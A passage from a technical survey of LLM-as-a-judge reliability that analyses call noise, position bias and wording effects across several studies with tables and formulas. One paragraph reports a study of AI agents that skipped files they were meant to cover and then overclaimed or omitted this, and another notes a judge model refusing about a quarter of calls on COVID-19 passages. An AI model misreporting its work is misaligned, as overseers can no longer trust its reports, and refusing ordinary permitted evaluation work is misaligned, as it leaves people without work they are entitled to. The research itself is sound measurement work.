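The correction works if $f$ is about the same for every pair, but it can fail badly when noise is concentrated in a few. Suppose a judge is always right on three quarters of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 87.5% and its average $f$ is 12.5%, so the formula gives (0.875 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.25), or 100%. This implies that the judge has a correct underlying verdict even on the pairs where it is guessing. Comparing repeat and swap disagreement avoids this error because it doesn't assume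 an underlying verdict.

### Open models and frontier models

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. On 761 pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs 61.3% of the time. When three runs split two to one, two of the three comparisons between runs disagree, so two runs of Qwen3-32B disagreed at least 26% of the time on average.

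They also concluded that turning sampling off to remove this variation makes judges less accurate, but in their results a judge without sampling was about as accurate as a single sampled run. The task was to decide whether a summary is consistent with its source, and accuracy was averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries. Without sampling, Qwen3-32B scored 79.2%, against an average of 79.4% for a single sampled run, and the sampled runs had a standard deviation of 0.32 points. The other two judges scored 0.5 and 0.7 points lower without sampling, also no more than one standard deviation. The difference was clearer for a majority vote over three sampled runs, which scored 1.4 to 3.0 points higher than the run without sampling.

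Ayyagari (2026) tested stronger judges at temperature zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard ten times each, and its verdict never changed on 87.5% of them. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which gives an overall repeat disagreement of 4.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever changed its verdict, but on the comparisons where it did, two runs disagreed 34% of the time. The two judges differ mainly in how many comparisons get inconsistent verdicts, and much less in how evenly those verdicts split. Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud platform from returning stored answers to repeated requests, so the true disagreement rates could be higher.

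These changes mostly cancel out over a whole benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in its top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. But two Llama models with nearly equal win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (0.396 and 0.393) swapped places in four of those runs. Haiku's changes were rare, but they still altered its top five in at least 36% of comparisons between runs, because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

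*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model that doesn't accept a lower temperature, as the judge. The judge read 774 records of AI agents that had not opened every file they were supposed to cover, and decided whether each agent admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. The researchers sent each record to the judge eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the records. On average, 2.3% of a record's verdicts differed from its most common one. Classifying records this way may be easier to do consistently than choosing between two good responses.

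The table converts the main results to repeat disagreement. The judges worked on different material, so the rows don't rank them.

| Source | Judge | Calls per item | Temperature | Reported result | Repeat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | 50, in random order | 1.0 | Minority share of 13.6% | About 18% |
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5 in each order | 0.7 | Self-consistency of 91–95% | 5–16% |
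| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B | 3 | Sampling on | All runs agree on 61.3% of pairs | 26–39% |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models | 10, in fixed order | 0 | Repeat disagreement | 0.1–9.7% |
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Default | Minority share of 2.3% | 2.3–4.5% |

### Why a reliability coefficient describes the items too

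Many researchers summarise consistency in a single coefficient. Haldar and Hockenmaier use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{expected disagreement}}$$

Suppose a judge's repeat disagreement is 10%. If its verdicts split evenly between the two labels, chance would produce 50% disagreement, so alpha is 0.80. If 90% of its verdicts go to one label, perhaps because one model in the comparison is much stronger, chance disagreement is only 18%, and alpha falls to 0.44 even though the judge is equally noisy.

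This makes coefficients hard to compare between studies. Haldar and Hockenmaier's alphas on MT-Bench range from 0.27 to 0.56, while *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports 0.93 to 0.99 for a dozen judges on the same benchmark. Better judges probably explain much of the gap, but the choice of pairs and settings can also change alpha.

Zhu's experiment with short science answers shows how strong the effect of the items can be. As the previous section described, a scorer with no errors at all would have received a KR-20 of 0.52, the same as the real judge. KR-20 rises when answers that satisfy one item on the checklist also tend to satisfy the others. With $K$ items and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between them, it is approximately

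$$\frac{K\bar\rho}{1+(K-1)\bar\rho}$$

Zhu put a random selection of the ten facts into each answer, so the items were only weakly correlated, at 0.098. The formula therefore gives 0.52 for the error-free verdicts, a value that comes entirely from how Zhu built the answers. A judge's errors can also raise or lower the coefficient.

Zhu also simulated a judge with the real judge's error rate of 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in completeness. KR-20 was 0.01 when all the answers had the same expected completeness and 0.68 when they differed most. KR-20 was also nearly the same for a judge with a 10% error rate on one set of answers (0.451) and a judge with twice that error rate on a more varied set (0.457).

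Yagubyan's scores have the same weakness. When the judges scored each answer from 1 to 10, their intraclass correlations, which measure the share of the variance that comes from real differences between answers, were 0.58 and 0.77, which Yagubyan classes as poor to moderate and moderate to good. But the answers were all strong, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so there was little real difference between them. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would give a correlation of about 0.92. Developers who want to know how often a label would change can learn more by measuring how often repeated judgments of their own pairs disagree.

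### Where the noise is

Most call noise comes from close comparisons. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers and calls the study a stress test, and Ayyagari's unstable rankings involve models with almost equal scores. Ayyagari adds that an unstable result doesn't prove that a comparison is close, because an ambiguous question or the judge's own reasoning could cause it too. Missing information also adds noise. When the judge scored second-turn answers from MT-Bench without seeing the first turn, the higher-scoring of two models changed between runs 7.5% of the time, compared with 5.4% for first-turn answers.

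The evidence that subjective tasks are noisier is weaker. Yagubyan divides the questions into an easy group, with an average minority share of 2.9%, and a hard group, with 23.6%, and finds that the hard group is mostly writing, coding and reasoning. But Yagubyan defined the groups by minority share, so a gap between them was guaranteed. Some of the per-question results also don't fit the claim well. Maths averaged 20% for both judges, well above the overall average, while role play was at zero for both. Ethics was at zero for GPT-4o-mini but averaged 27% for GPT-4.1-mini. With only two to four questions per category, the differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judges were least consistent about the fluency of summaries, which does sound subjective. However, they measured consistency with alpha, which would also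 be low if nearly all the summaries were fluent and received similar scores.

### What repetition cannot show

Asking the same question again with the same order and instructions doesn't reveal position bias, wording effects or a preference for longer responses. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same answer more often at lower temperatures but agreed with people no more often, so consistency can improve in ordinary use without accuracy improving.

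Even when call noise is very small, another judge may disagree. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini as a judge at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and repeated each of 200 evaluations per task ten times. The ten scores for one sample, on a scale from 0 to 1, had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on what the judge was assessing. When three judges from different companies scored the same samples, the standard deviation between judges was two to four times larger.

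The researchers traced part of this gap to different standards. When judging whether an answer was faithful to its source text, GPT-4o mini marked the answer down unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference. More calls to either model would have measured its standard more precisely but would not have shown which standard was right.

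## Swapping the order of the two responses

Researchers have to show the judge each pair in both orders to find position bias, because repeated calls don't reveal it. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with three judges. They called GPT-3.5 twice at a temperature of 0.7 on each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench to get two similar answers, and each judge compared the two in both orders. They then renamed the two assistants in the instructions and repeated the test to see whether a judge favoured a position or the name attached to it.

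| Judge | Names | Same result in both orders | Favours the first answer | Favours the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | Default | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude v1 | Renamed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Default | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Renamed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | Default | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | Renamed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |

With the default names, GPT-4 changed its result on 28 of the 80 questions when the order was swapped. It favoured whichever answer came first on 24 and whichever came second on four. Random variation between calls would have split the 28 about evenly, so most of the changes come from position bias. If all 28 were complete reversals, the six-to-one imbalance would correspond to a $\beta$ of about 0.45 in the model of Zhang and colleagues. This figure is rough because the judges could also declare ties.

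Claude v1's preference for the first answer mostly disappeared after the renaming and was replaced by a weaker preference for the second. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model also favoured the name "Assistant A". A plain swap test can't separate a preference for the name from a preference for the position, because the name stays with the position when the answers trade places.

Wang and colleagues studied the same bias in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (2023). According to *Reliability without Validity*, their work and a later study found that 25% to 50% of verdicts change after a swap, depending on the judge.

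### Calling a disagreement a tie

Zheng and colleagues proposed a remedy that many researchers still use. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a response wins only if the judge prefers it both times. If the two results conflict, the pair counts as a tie. The rule treats both positions the same, so a bias towards one of them can't give either response an advantage.

However, the rule doesn't distinguish position bias from call noise. The biased judge from the basic calculation (0.9 and 0.6) and the unbiased one (0.7 in both orders) would both produce 42% ties.

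The rule also leaves fewer labels and requires a second call per pair. On about 3,060 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 and the human voter both named a winner 1,944 times, compared with 1,567 for GPT-3.5 and 1,475 for Claude. On those remaining votes, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 87% of the time, GPT-3.5 83% and Claude 84%. The weaker judges look nearly as good as GPT-4 partly because the rule removed more of their verdicts.

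The researchers mention that positions can instead be assigned at random, which takes less computation. Over many pairs, a judge's preference for one position then favours neither model, but each label still depends on the order in which the judge saw that pair.

### Measuring direction as well as frequency

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a much larger test, with 15 judges and over 150,000 evaluations. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with those of one fixed model, Vicuna-13B, and had to name a winner. On DevBench, a software-development benchmark, they compared ten models' answers with human ones and could declare ties. To measure call noise, each judge also judged a smaller sample three times at temperature 1.

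They report three numbers for each judge. Repetition stability is the average share of a prompt's verdicts that match the most common one, or one minus the minority share. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge gives the same result in both orders, or one minus the swap disagreement. Preference fairness gives the direction of the inconsistent results, from −1 for a judge that always favours the first position to 1 for one that always favours the second.

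The formula for preference fairness looks complicated. Let $f$ be the share of all pairs on which the judge favours the first position, and $s$ the share on which it favours the second. Shi and colleagues weight each share by its proportion of the inconsistent pairs and rescale the result. But the weights cancel:

$$s\cdot\frac{s}{s+f} - f\cdot\frac{f}{s+f} = \frac{s^2-f^2}{s+f} = s-f$$

So preference fairness is the difference between the two shares. For a judge that must name a winner, the expected preference fairness on a pair is $q(1-p) - p(1-q) = q-p$, using the probabilities from the section on repeating and swapping. Like the directional estimate of Zhang and colleagues, it is therefore unaffected by call noise but misses leans that go in opposite directions on different pairs.

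Shi and colleagues argue that the position bias of capable judges isn't due to chance, because these judges' repetition stability is generally above 0.85 and exceeds 0.95 for the best. This evidence is strong for some judges and weak for others, since even a judge with a stability of 0.96 may flip its choice fairly often. Shi and colleagues' MT-Bench results can be corrected directly for this random flipping. With three forced choices per prompt, the rate at which two repeats disagree is twice the minority share, and subtracting it from the rate at which choices change after a swap gives the position effect.

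| Judge on MT-Bench | Swap disagreement | Repeat disagreement | Difference | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| o1-mini | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o and o1-mini have the same raw swap rate, but nearly all of GPT-4o's flips come from position, while about five sixths of o1-mini's come from random variation between calls that would appear without any swap. The repeats cover only 96 pairs and the swaps 2,400, so small differences in the table aren't reliable, but the difference between these two models is large.

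Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the same verdict on every repeat but changed its choice on a third of the pairs after a swap. It favoured the second position on about 20% of pairs and the first on about 13%. These opposite biases mostly cancel in the average, so its preference fairness is only 0.07, and someone who looked only at that figure would conclude that order hardly affected its choices.

### Closer responses, more flips

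Judges change their verdict after a swap more often when the two responses are similar in quality. Shi and colleagues measure this similarity with the "answer quality gap", the distance between a model's win rate and the 0.5 expected if every comparison were a tie. An inconsistent pair counts as half a win. Suppose a model wins six of ten comparisons in both orders, loses two in both and gets inconsistent results on the other two. Its win rate is 0.7, so the gap is 0.2. Their plot of position consistency against win rate forms a clear parabola, with the lowest consistency near 0.5.

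Part of that curve follows from how the two quantities are defined. If a model has $W$ consistent wins, $L$ consistent losses and no ties among $n$ pairs, the gap is $|W-L|/2n$ and position consistency is $(W+L)/n$, so consistency can never be less than twice the gap. A judge that always picked the first response would give every model a win rate of 50% and a gap of zero, even if one model's answers were far better. We therefore can't tell from the plot whether judges show more position bias when models are close in quality, or whether position bias makes the models look close.

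*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoids this problem by setting the difficulty before the judging. The researchers built two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Scores from a separate model confirmed that the hard set's answers varied less in quality. Thirteen judges then compared every pair in both orders, which took 19,500 calls per judge for each set.

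| Judge | Verdict changed after a swap, easy set | Verdict changed after a swap, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

The rates roughly tripled. The raw rates in the same paper's smaller sample, where Qwen3-4B reached 44.4%, therefore depend on the choice of pairs as well as on the judges. A developer who compares two answers from one chatbot, as is common when collecting training labels, will probably see rates closer to those on the hard set.

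These figures combine position bias with call noise, as the researchers note, because the judges ran at their default temperatures and made one call in each order. The researchers also suspect that a judge applies different criteria to different comparisons on the same question, which could also cause flips. When judges wrote one set of criteria per question and reused it for every pair, the swap rate fell by 16.1%. This suggests that unstable standards cause some of the inconsistency, though far from all of it.

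### The most repeatable judge was also the most biased

The June 2026 study *Reliability without Validity* covers about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges from nine providers, collected in March and April 2026. The researchers set the temperature to zero and prevented the servers from returning stored answers. To run all the judges under similar conditions, they also turned off or restricted reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, where the provider allowed it.

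They measured position bias on MT-Bench, showing each of its 2,391 pairs in both orders. Their statistic is the distance between the first position's share of wins and one half:

$$\text{position bias} = |P(\text{first wins}) - 0.5|$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest bias, 0.002, and Qwen 3 8B the highest, 0.192. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 were both at 0.004. Smaller and cheaper models generally did worse, and models from the same company could differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, about sixty times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models weren't always better, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.038 and GPT-5.4 at 0.083.

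The researchers had predicted that three models with built-in reasoning would stay below 0.05. Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) did not. This doesn't show that reasoning fails to reduce position bias, because they had suppressed the models' reasoning. They make no claim about how the same models behave with reasoning switched on.

For 17 of the judges, the researchers also repeated each comparison three to five times on MT-Bench and on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the strongest position bias, also had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench, 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash was second in both position bias and reliability (0.988). The researchers call this the "consistency–bias paradox" and recommend that anyone who finds a reliability above 0.95 check that position bias is below 0.10.

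Position bias and repeatability are not mathematically orthogonal, though they have been described that way, because a strong bias requires high repeatability. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the judge picks a given response when it appears first and second, the position effect is $d = p-q$. The probability that two runs on the same order disagree, averaged over both orders, can't exceed $(1-d^2)/2$, which is 0.095 at $d = 0.9$. A judge whose choice depends almost entirely on position must give the same verdict nearly every time it sees the same order.

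### Taking call noise out of the flip rates

The median judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. These rates can be corrected for random variation between runs because the study also repeated its judgments. The study describes test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha, but the published values behave like a plain agreement rate. For example, Qwen 3 8B's individual runs differed from its majority verdict 0.5% of the time, which implies that two runs would disagree between 0.75% and 1% of the time. One minus its published reliability is 0.8%, which falls within that range. The table therefore uses one minus reliability as the rate of disagreement between repeats.

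| Judge | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: repeat | MT-Bench: difference | JudgeBench: swap | JudgeBench: repeat | JudgeBench: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.181 | 0.367 | 0.021 | 0.346 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.181 | 0.112 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.137 | 0.111 | 0.026 | 0.196 | 0.132 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.127 | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0.380 | 0.104 | 0.276 |
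| GPT-5.4 | 0.114 | 0.068 | 0.046 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.038 | 0.042 | −0.004 | 0.022 | 0.026 | −0.004 |
| Average of 17 judges | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.043 | 0.173 | 0.087 | 0.086 |

Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 have about the same swap rate on MT-Bench, but after correcting for call noise, Qwen's position effect is more than two and a half times as large as MiniMax's. Most of MiniMax's flips would also have occurred between two calls in the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 has no measurable position effect on either benchmark, and its few flips are consistent with call noise.

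On average, about 57% of the flips on MT-Bench and half of those on JudgeBench are call noise. On JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, the noise is about 50% higher and the position effect is twice as large. The flip rate may compare the majority verdicts for the two orders instead of single calls. If so, it already excludes some of the noise, and these corrected figures are too low.

### When the average hides the bias

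The position bias measured in *Reliability without Validity* is also an average, so a bias toward the first response on some pairs can cancel a bias toward the second on others, as happened with Gemini 1.5 Flash. These opposite biases show up only in the flip rate.

MiniMax M2.7 may also favor the first response on some pairs and the second on others. Its average position bias on MT-Bench is only 0.020, but its corrected swap rate of 0.069 corresponds to a typical position effect of about 0.26 per pair, so the effects must largely cancel. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest average bias, 0.002, but it wasn't among the 17 judges that the researchers tested for flips, so it could also have opposite biases on different pairs. It changed its verdict on a quarter of the hard pairs in the 2025 test, though an unknown share of those changes came from random variation between calls.

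The flip rates and position biases reported in *Reliability without Validity* are also inconsistent with each other. If a judge always names a winner, its flip rate must be at least twice its position bias. For Qwen 3 8B that minimum would be 0.384, but the reported flip rate is 0.189. Nine of the 17 judges have flip rates below their minimum on MT-Bench.

Ties could explain it. The definition doesn't specify how they count, and if a tie counts as the first position not winning, a judge that favored neither position but declared ties 38% of the time would get a position bias of 0.19. Or the researchers may have reported the whole gap between the two positions' shares of wins instead of half of it. That would fit the data better, because the flip rates of the most biased judges nearly equal their reported bias (0.189 against 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and 0.122 against 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash).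 The finding about Qwen holds either way, because its flip rate far exceeds its call noise, but the exact bias values are less certain.

### Does the lean belong to the judge?

If a model's position bias were fixed, a developer could measure it once and correct every later label for it. Zhang and colleagues assume something close to a fixed bias when they give each judge a single $\beta$.

Some judges have a similar position bias across benchmarks. In the study by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o favoured the first response by the same amount on both benchmarks, with a preference fairness score of −0.12. Claude 3 Opus favoured the second on both, with scores of 0.22 and 0.29.

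Other judges' leans changed a lot between the two benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no overall lean on MT-Bench (0.01) but favoured the second response on DevBench (0.22). Claude 3 Haiku's lean towards the second response rose from 0.18 to 0.75, and it favoured that position on about three quarters of the DevBench pairs. GPT-4 went from almost no lean (0.02) to a lean towards the first response (−0.13). The judges could declare ties only on DevBench, so the answer format may have caused some of these changes.

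Older results add to the doubt. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 had a preference fairness of about −0.49 on the same scale, one of the strongest leans towards the first response in any of these studies. Shi and colleagues measured 0.06 and −0.02 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results aren't directly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues used answers of nearly equal quality, where position should matter most, and OpenAI updated the model between the two tests. But a difference in quality alone can weaken a fixed lean, not reverse it.

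GPT-4o-mini is the judge with the most measurements. Its raw swap rate was 12.7% on MT-Bench, 16.4% on the easy set from the 2025 test, 38.0% on JudgeBench and 50.2% on the hard set. Whether it favors the first or second position is much less clear. The apparent preference for the first position in Yagubyan's results may be a preference for GPT-4o-mini's own answers, as the previous section explained. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini in both orders on pairs of summaries from SummEval, a dataset with ratings from experts and crowdworkers, and detected a systematic order effect. The 0.047 in *Reliability without Validity* is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which position the judge favored. These results don't justify applying a correction from one dataset to another.

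Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias comes either from the training data or from the way these models read text left to right. Reading direction alone would probably bias a given judge the same way on every task, so the reversals suggest that the task, the instructions or the answer format also matters. Shi and colleagues found that the judge's model family, the models it compares and the type of task all help predict both consistency and direction, while text length has very little influence.

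A judge's lean toward one position can also produce misleading results if the dataset has a fixed order. The standard program for loading RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,981 pairs in which people preferred one response, always puts the preferred response first, so a judge that always chose the first response would get a perfect score. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, would be zero for every judge, because with only one correct label the agreement expected by chance equals the observed agreement. *Reliability without Validity* randomised the order of each pair, and its 21 judges then had kappas between 0.616 and 0.898.

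## Changing the wording, the order and the call together

A rewording test, like a swap test, needs repeated calls for comparison, because call noise would change some of the verdicts anyway.

### Rewording the instructions

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran a test of this kind on 25 judges, nearly all at temperature zero. They used 880 items from existing datasets with human labels, covering four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing which of two passages better answers a query, and choosing the better of two chatbot responses. Each task has five versions of its instructions, and the judges evaluated every item under two of them. In one pair, one version asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other asks "Is the following statement accurate?", and both request a YES or NO.

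Each judge received an item four times, twice with each wording. The researchers could then compare how often two calls agree when the wording is the same and when it differs. The drop in agreement is the loss from rewording. With two possible verdicts, the expected loss is $(p-q)^2$, as in the swap test, but here $p$ and $q$ are the judge's probabilities of picking response 1 under the two wordings.

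| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges in the average | Average loss from rewording | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Truth of a statement | 2 | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Better chatbot response | 2 | 20 | 0.045 | No |
| More relevant passage | 2 | 24 | 0.034 | No |

After seeing the first judge's results, the researchers chose 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice. They grouped the judges by developer for this test, because seven of the 25 come from one company and related models probably react similarly to wording. Without the grouping, all four tasks would have passed.

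The evidence that wording has a practically important effect on preference labels is suggestive but not firm. A loss of 0.045 means that, for a judge with no call noise, a rewording would reverse about one verdict in 22. The judges' losses on this task ranged from zero for a DeepSeek model to 0.131 for Llama 4 Scout. Larger models didn't reliably have smaller losses. On the relevance task, the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters had losses of 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036.

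Much of the large effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which has more cutoffs between ratings where a verdict can change. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. If developers derive preference labels from separate scores, those scores will therefore probably change with the wording more often than a direct choice between two responses would, although most of the changes are by a single point.

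The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after review, and its faults show how easily a rewording test can go wrong. The correct response always came first in the pairwise tasks, the same flaw as in the standard program for loading RewardBench. One instruction asked whether a response contained factual errors, which reversed the meaning of YES, so a judge that answered both wordings correctly seemed to contradict itself. The researchers found the faulty instruction because the apparent flip rate was almost identical for every judge.

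### Why one call per wording isn't enough

On the coherence task, Llama 3 8B was more sensitive to wording than DeepSeek V4 Flash, although it gave the same rating under two different wordings for more summaries (66.8% against 61.6%). When the wording stayed the same, Llama always repeated its rating, while DeepSeek did so only 67.0% of the time. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 33.2 percentage points for Llama and 5.4 for DeepSeek. All of Llama's changes came from the wording, and most of DeepSeek's came from variation between repeated calls.

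Bellibatlu and colleagues warn against concluding that DeepSeek is insensitive to wording. They leave out any result where a judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of repeats, because such a judge's agreement has little room to fall further. This excluded 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task, including six on coherence.

If the calls are independent, however, the subtraction is right on average even for a noisy judge. Noise can reduce the true value of $(p-q)^2$, because it can pull both probabilities towards one half. DeepSeek's small loss may therefore be accurate for the test's settings but a poor guide to the same model's loss under other settings.

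A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, which is software that manages a model's work on longer tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and didn't let the researchers set the temperature. Haiku's agreement with itself on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, yet its measured loss from rewording also fell, from 0.206 to 0.124 on coherence and from 0.081 to 0.012 on chatbot responses.

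### Varying all three at once

Feng and colleagues collected over a million judgments from six judges on three benchmarks and used their four-part split to compare the judges. The benchmarks include LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which response follows the user's instructions, and RewardBench 2, which tests reward models.

In the first comparison, four judges assessed 50 LLMBar pairs four times per combination of wording and order, at a temperature of 1. The six versions of the instructions differed only in headings and separators.

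| Judge | Call noise | Wording | Order | Interaction | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.191 | 0.005 | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.250 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.080 | −0.001 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.110 | 0.017 | 0.160 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.165 |

Call noise makes up 76.3% of total disagreement for Qwen and 88.5% for GPT-OSS. For Gemma and Haiku, order is the largest estimated component. Gemma and Haiku have almost the same total disagreement, but Haiku has four times as much call noise. Haiku's order component is only 0.029 above its call noise, and a different choice of pairs could reverse that gap.

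In this comparison, the correction reversed the ranking of Qwen and Gemma by wording effect. Call noise had added 0.020 to Qwen's uncorrected estimate and less than 0.002 to Gemma's.

The second comparison used 24 real rewordings and two repeats, on 40 pairs from LLMBar and 40 from JudgeBench. Feng and colleagues report both the uncorrected and the corrected wording estimates. With this design, the two always differ by 23/96 of the call noise, and the last column of the table uses that relation.

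| Judge | Benchmark | Wording, uncorrected | Wording, corrected | Order | Interaction | Call noise (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | LLMBar | 0.072 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | JudgeBench | 0.097 | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.011 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | LLMBar | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.014 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | JudgeBench | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.06 |
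| GPT-OSS-120B | LLMBar | 0.034 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | JudgeBench | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | LLMBar | 0.034 | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | JudgeBench | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | LLMBar | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.065 | 0.006 | 0.08 |

On LLMBar, Qwen has the largest uncorrected wording estimate and the smallest corrected one, and the opposite is true of Gemma 4. The corrected estimates are too close together to rank the judges. Each corresponds to a typical shift of six to eight percentage points in the judge's chance of picking a given response.

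The order component varies far more. For Qwen it is about five times as large on JudgeBench as on LLMBar, and for Gemma 4 nearly three times as large. For the two OpenAI models it is a quarter to a third as large on JudgeBench as on LLMBar. Position bias therefore depends on the combination of judge and task, as the swap tests suggested. Haiku's largest component was order in the first comparison and call noise in the second, even though both used LLMBar.

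The table omits Haiku's results on JudgeBench because 82% of its outputs contained no readable verdict, and more than half of all outputs stopped at the length limit. Feng and colleagues treat unreadable output as a separate verdict, so results like these mostly measure whether the judge follows the required format. Bellibatlu and colleagues count unreadable output as disagreement but leave out refusals. In their relevance task, which uses passages about COVID-19, a Claude Sonnet model refused about a quarter of the calls and produced unreadable output in another 22%.

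### Lower temperature, larger wording effect

Feng and colleagues measured how temperature changes the mix of errors in Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each judge compared 40 pairs under 48 wordings and in both orders, repeating each combination four times at each of three temperatures (1, 0.2 and 0). That took 46,080 calls per judge.

When the temperature dropped from 1 to 0, Qwen's call noise fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while its wording component rose from 0.011 to 0.054 and its order component from 0.055 to 0.178. Swapping the order typically shifted Qwen's chance of picking a response by about 33 percentage points at temperature 1 and 60 points at temperature 0. Together, the wording and order components rose by 0.166, just under half of the drop in call noise. The rest either moved into the interaction or disappeared because different wordings and orders led to the same verdict.

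The mechanism is the one in the earlier example of a judge with shares of 60% and 40%, and a model with two wordings gives it in general form. Suppose one wording favours response 1 by a logit gap of $a$, and the other favours response 2 by the same amount, whatever the order. At temperature $T$, the judge picks response 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-a/T})$ under the first wording and $1/(1+e^{a/T})$ under the second. The two components are then

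$$U_{\text{wording}} = \frac{1}{2}\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{a}{2T}\right), \qquad U_{\text{call}} = \frac{1}{2\cosh^2\!\left(\frac{a}{2T}\right)}$$

and they always add up to one half. Lowering the temperature therefore shrinks call noise and raises the wording component by the same amount, while the judge's underlying preferences, given by $a$, stay the same.

This happens only when the wordings favour different responses. If a judge picks response 1 with a probability of 60% under one wording and 70% under another, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises these probabilities to 98% and more than 99.9%, so both the call noise and the wording effect nearly vanish. Qwen's wording component rose, so on some pairs its wordings must have favoured opposite responses. The same argument applies to the two orders, and Qwen's order component grew by almost three times as much as its wording component.

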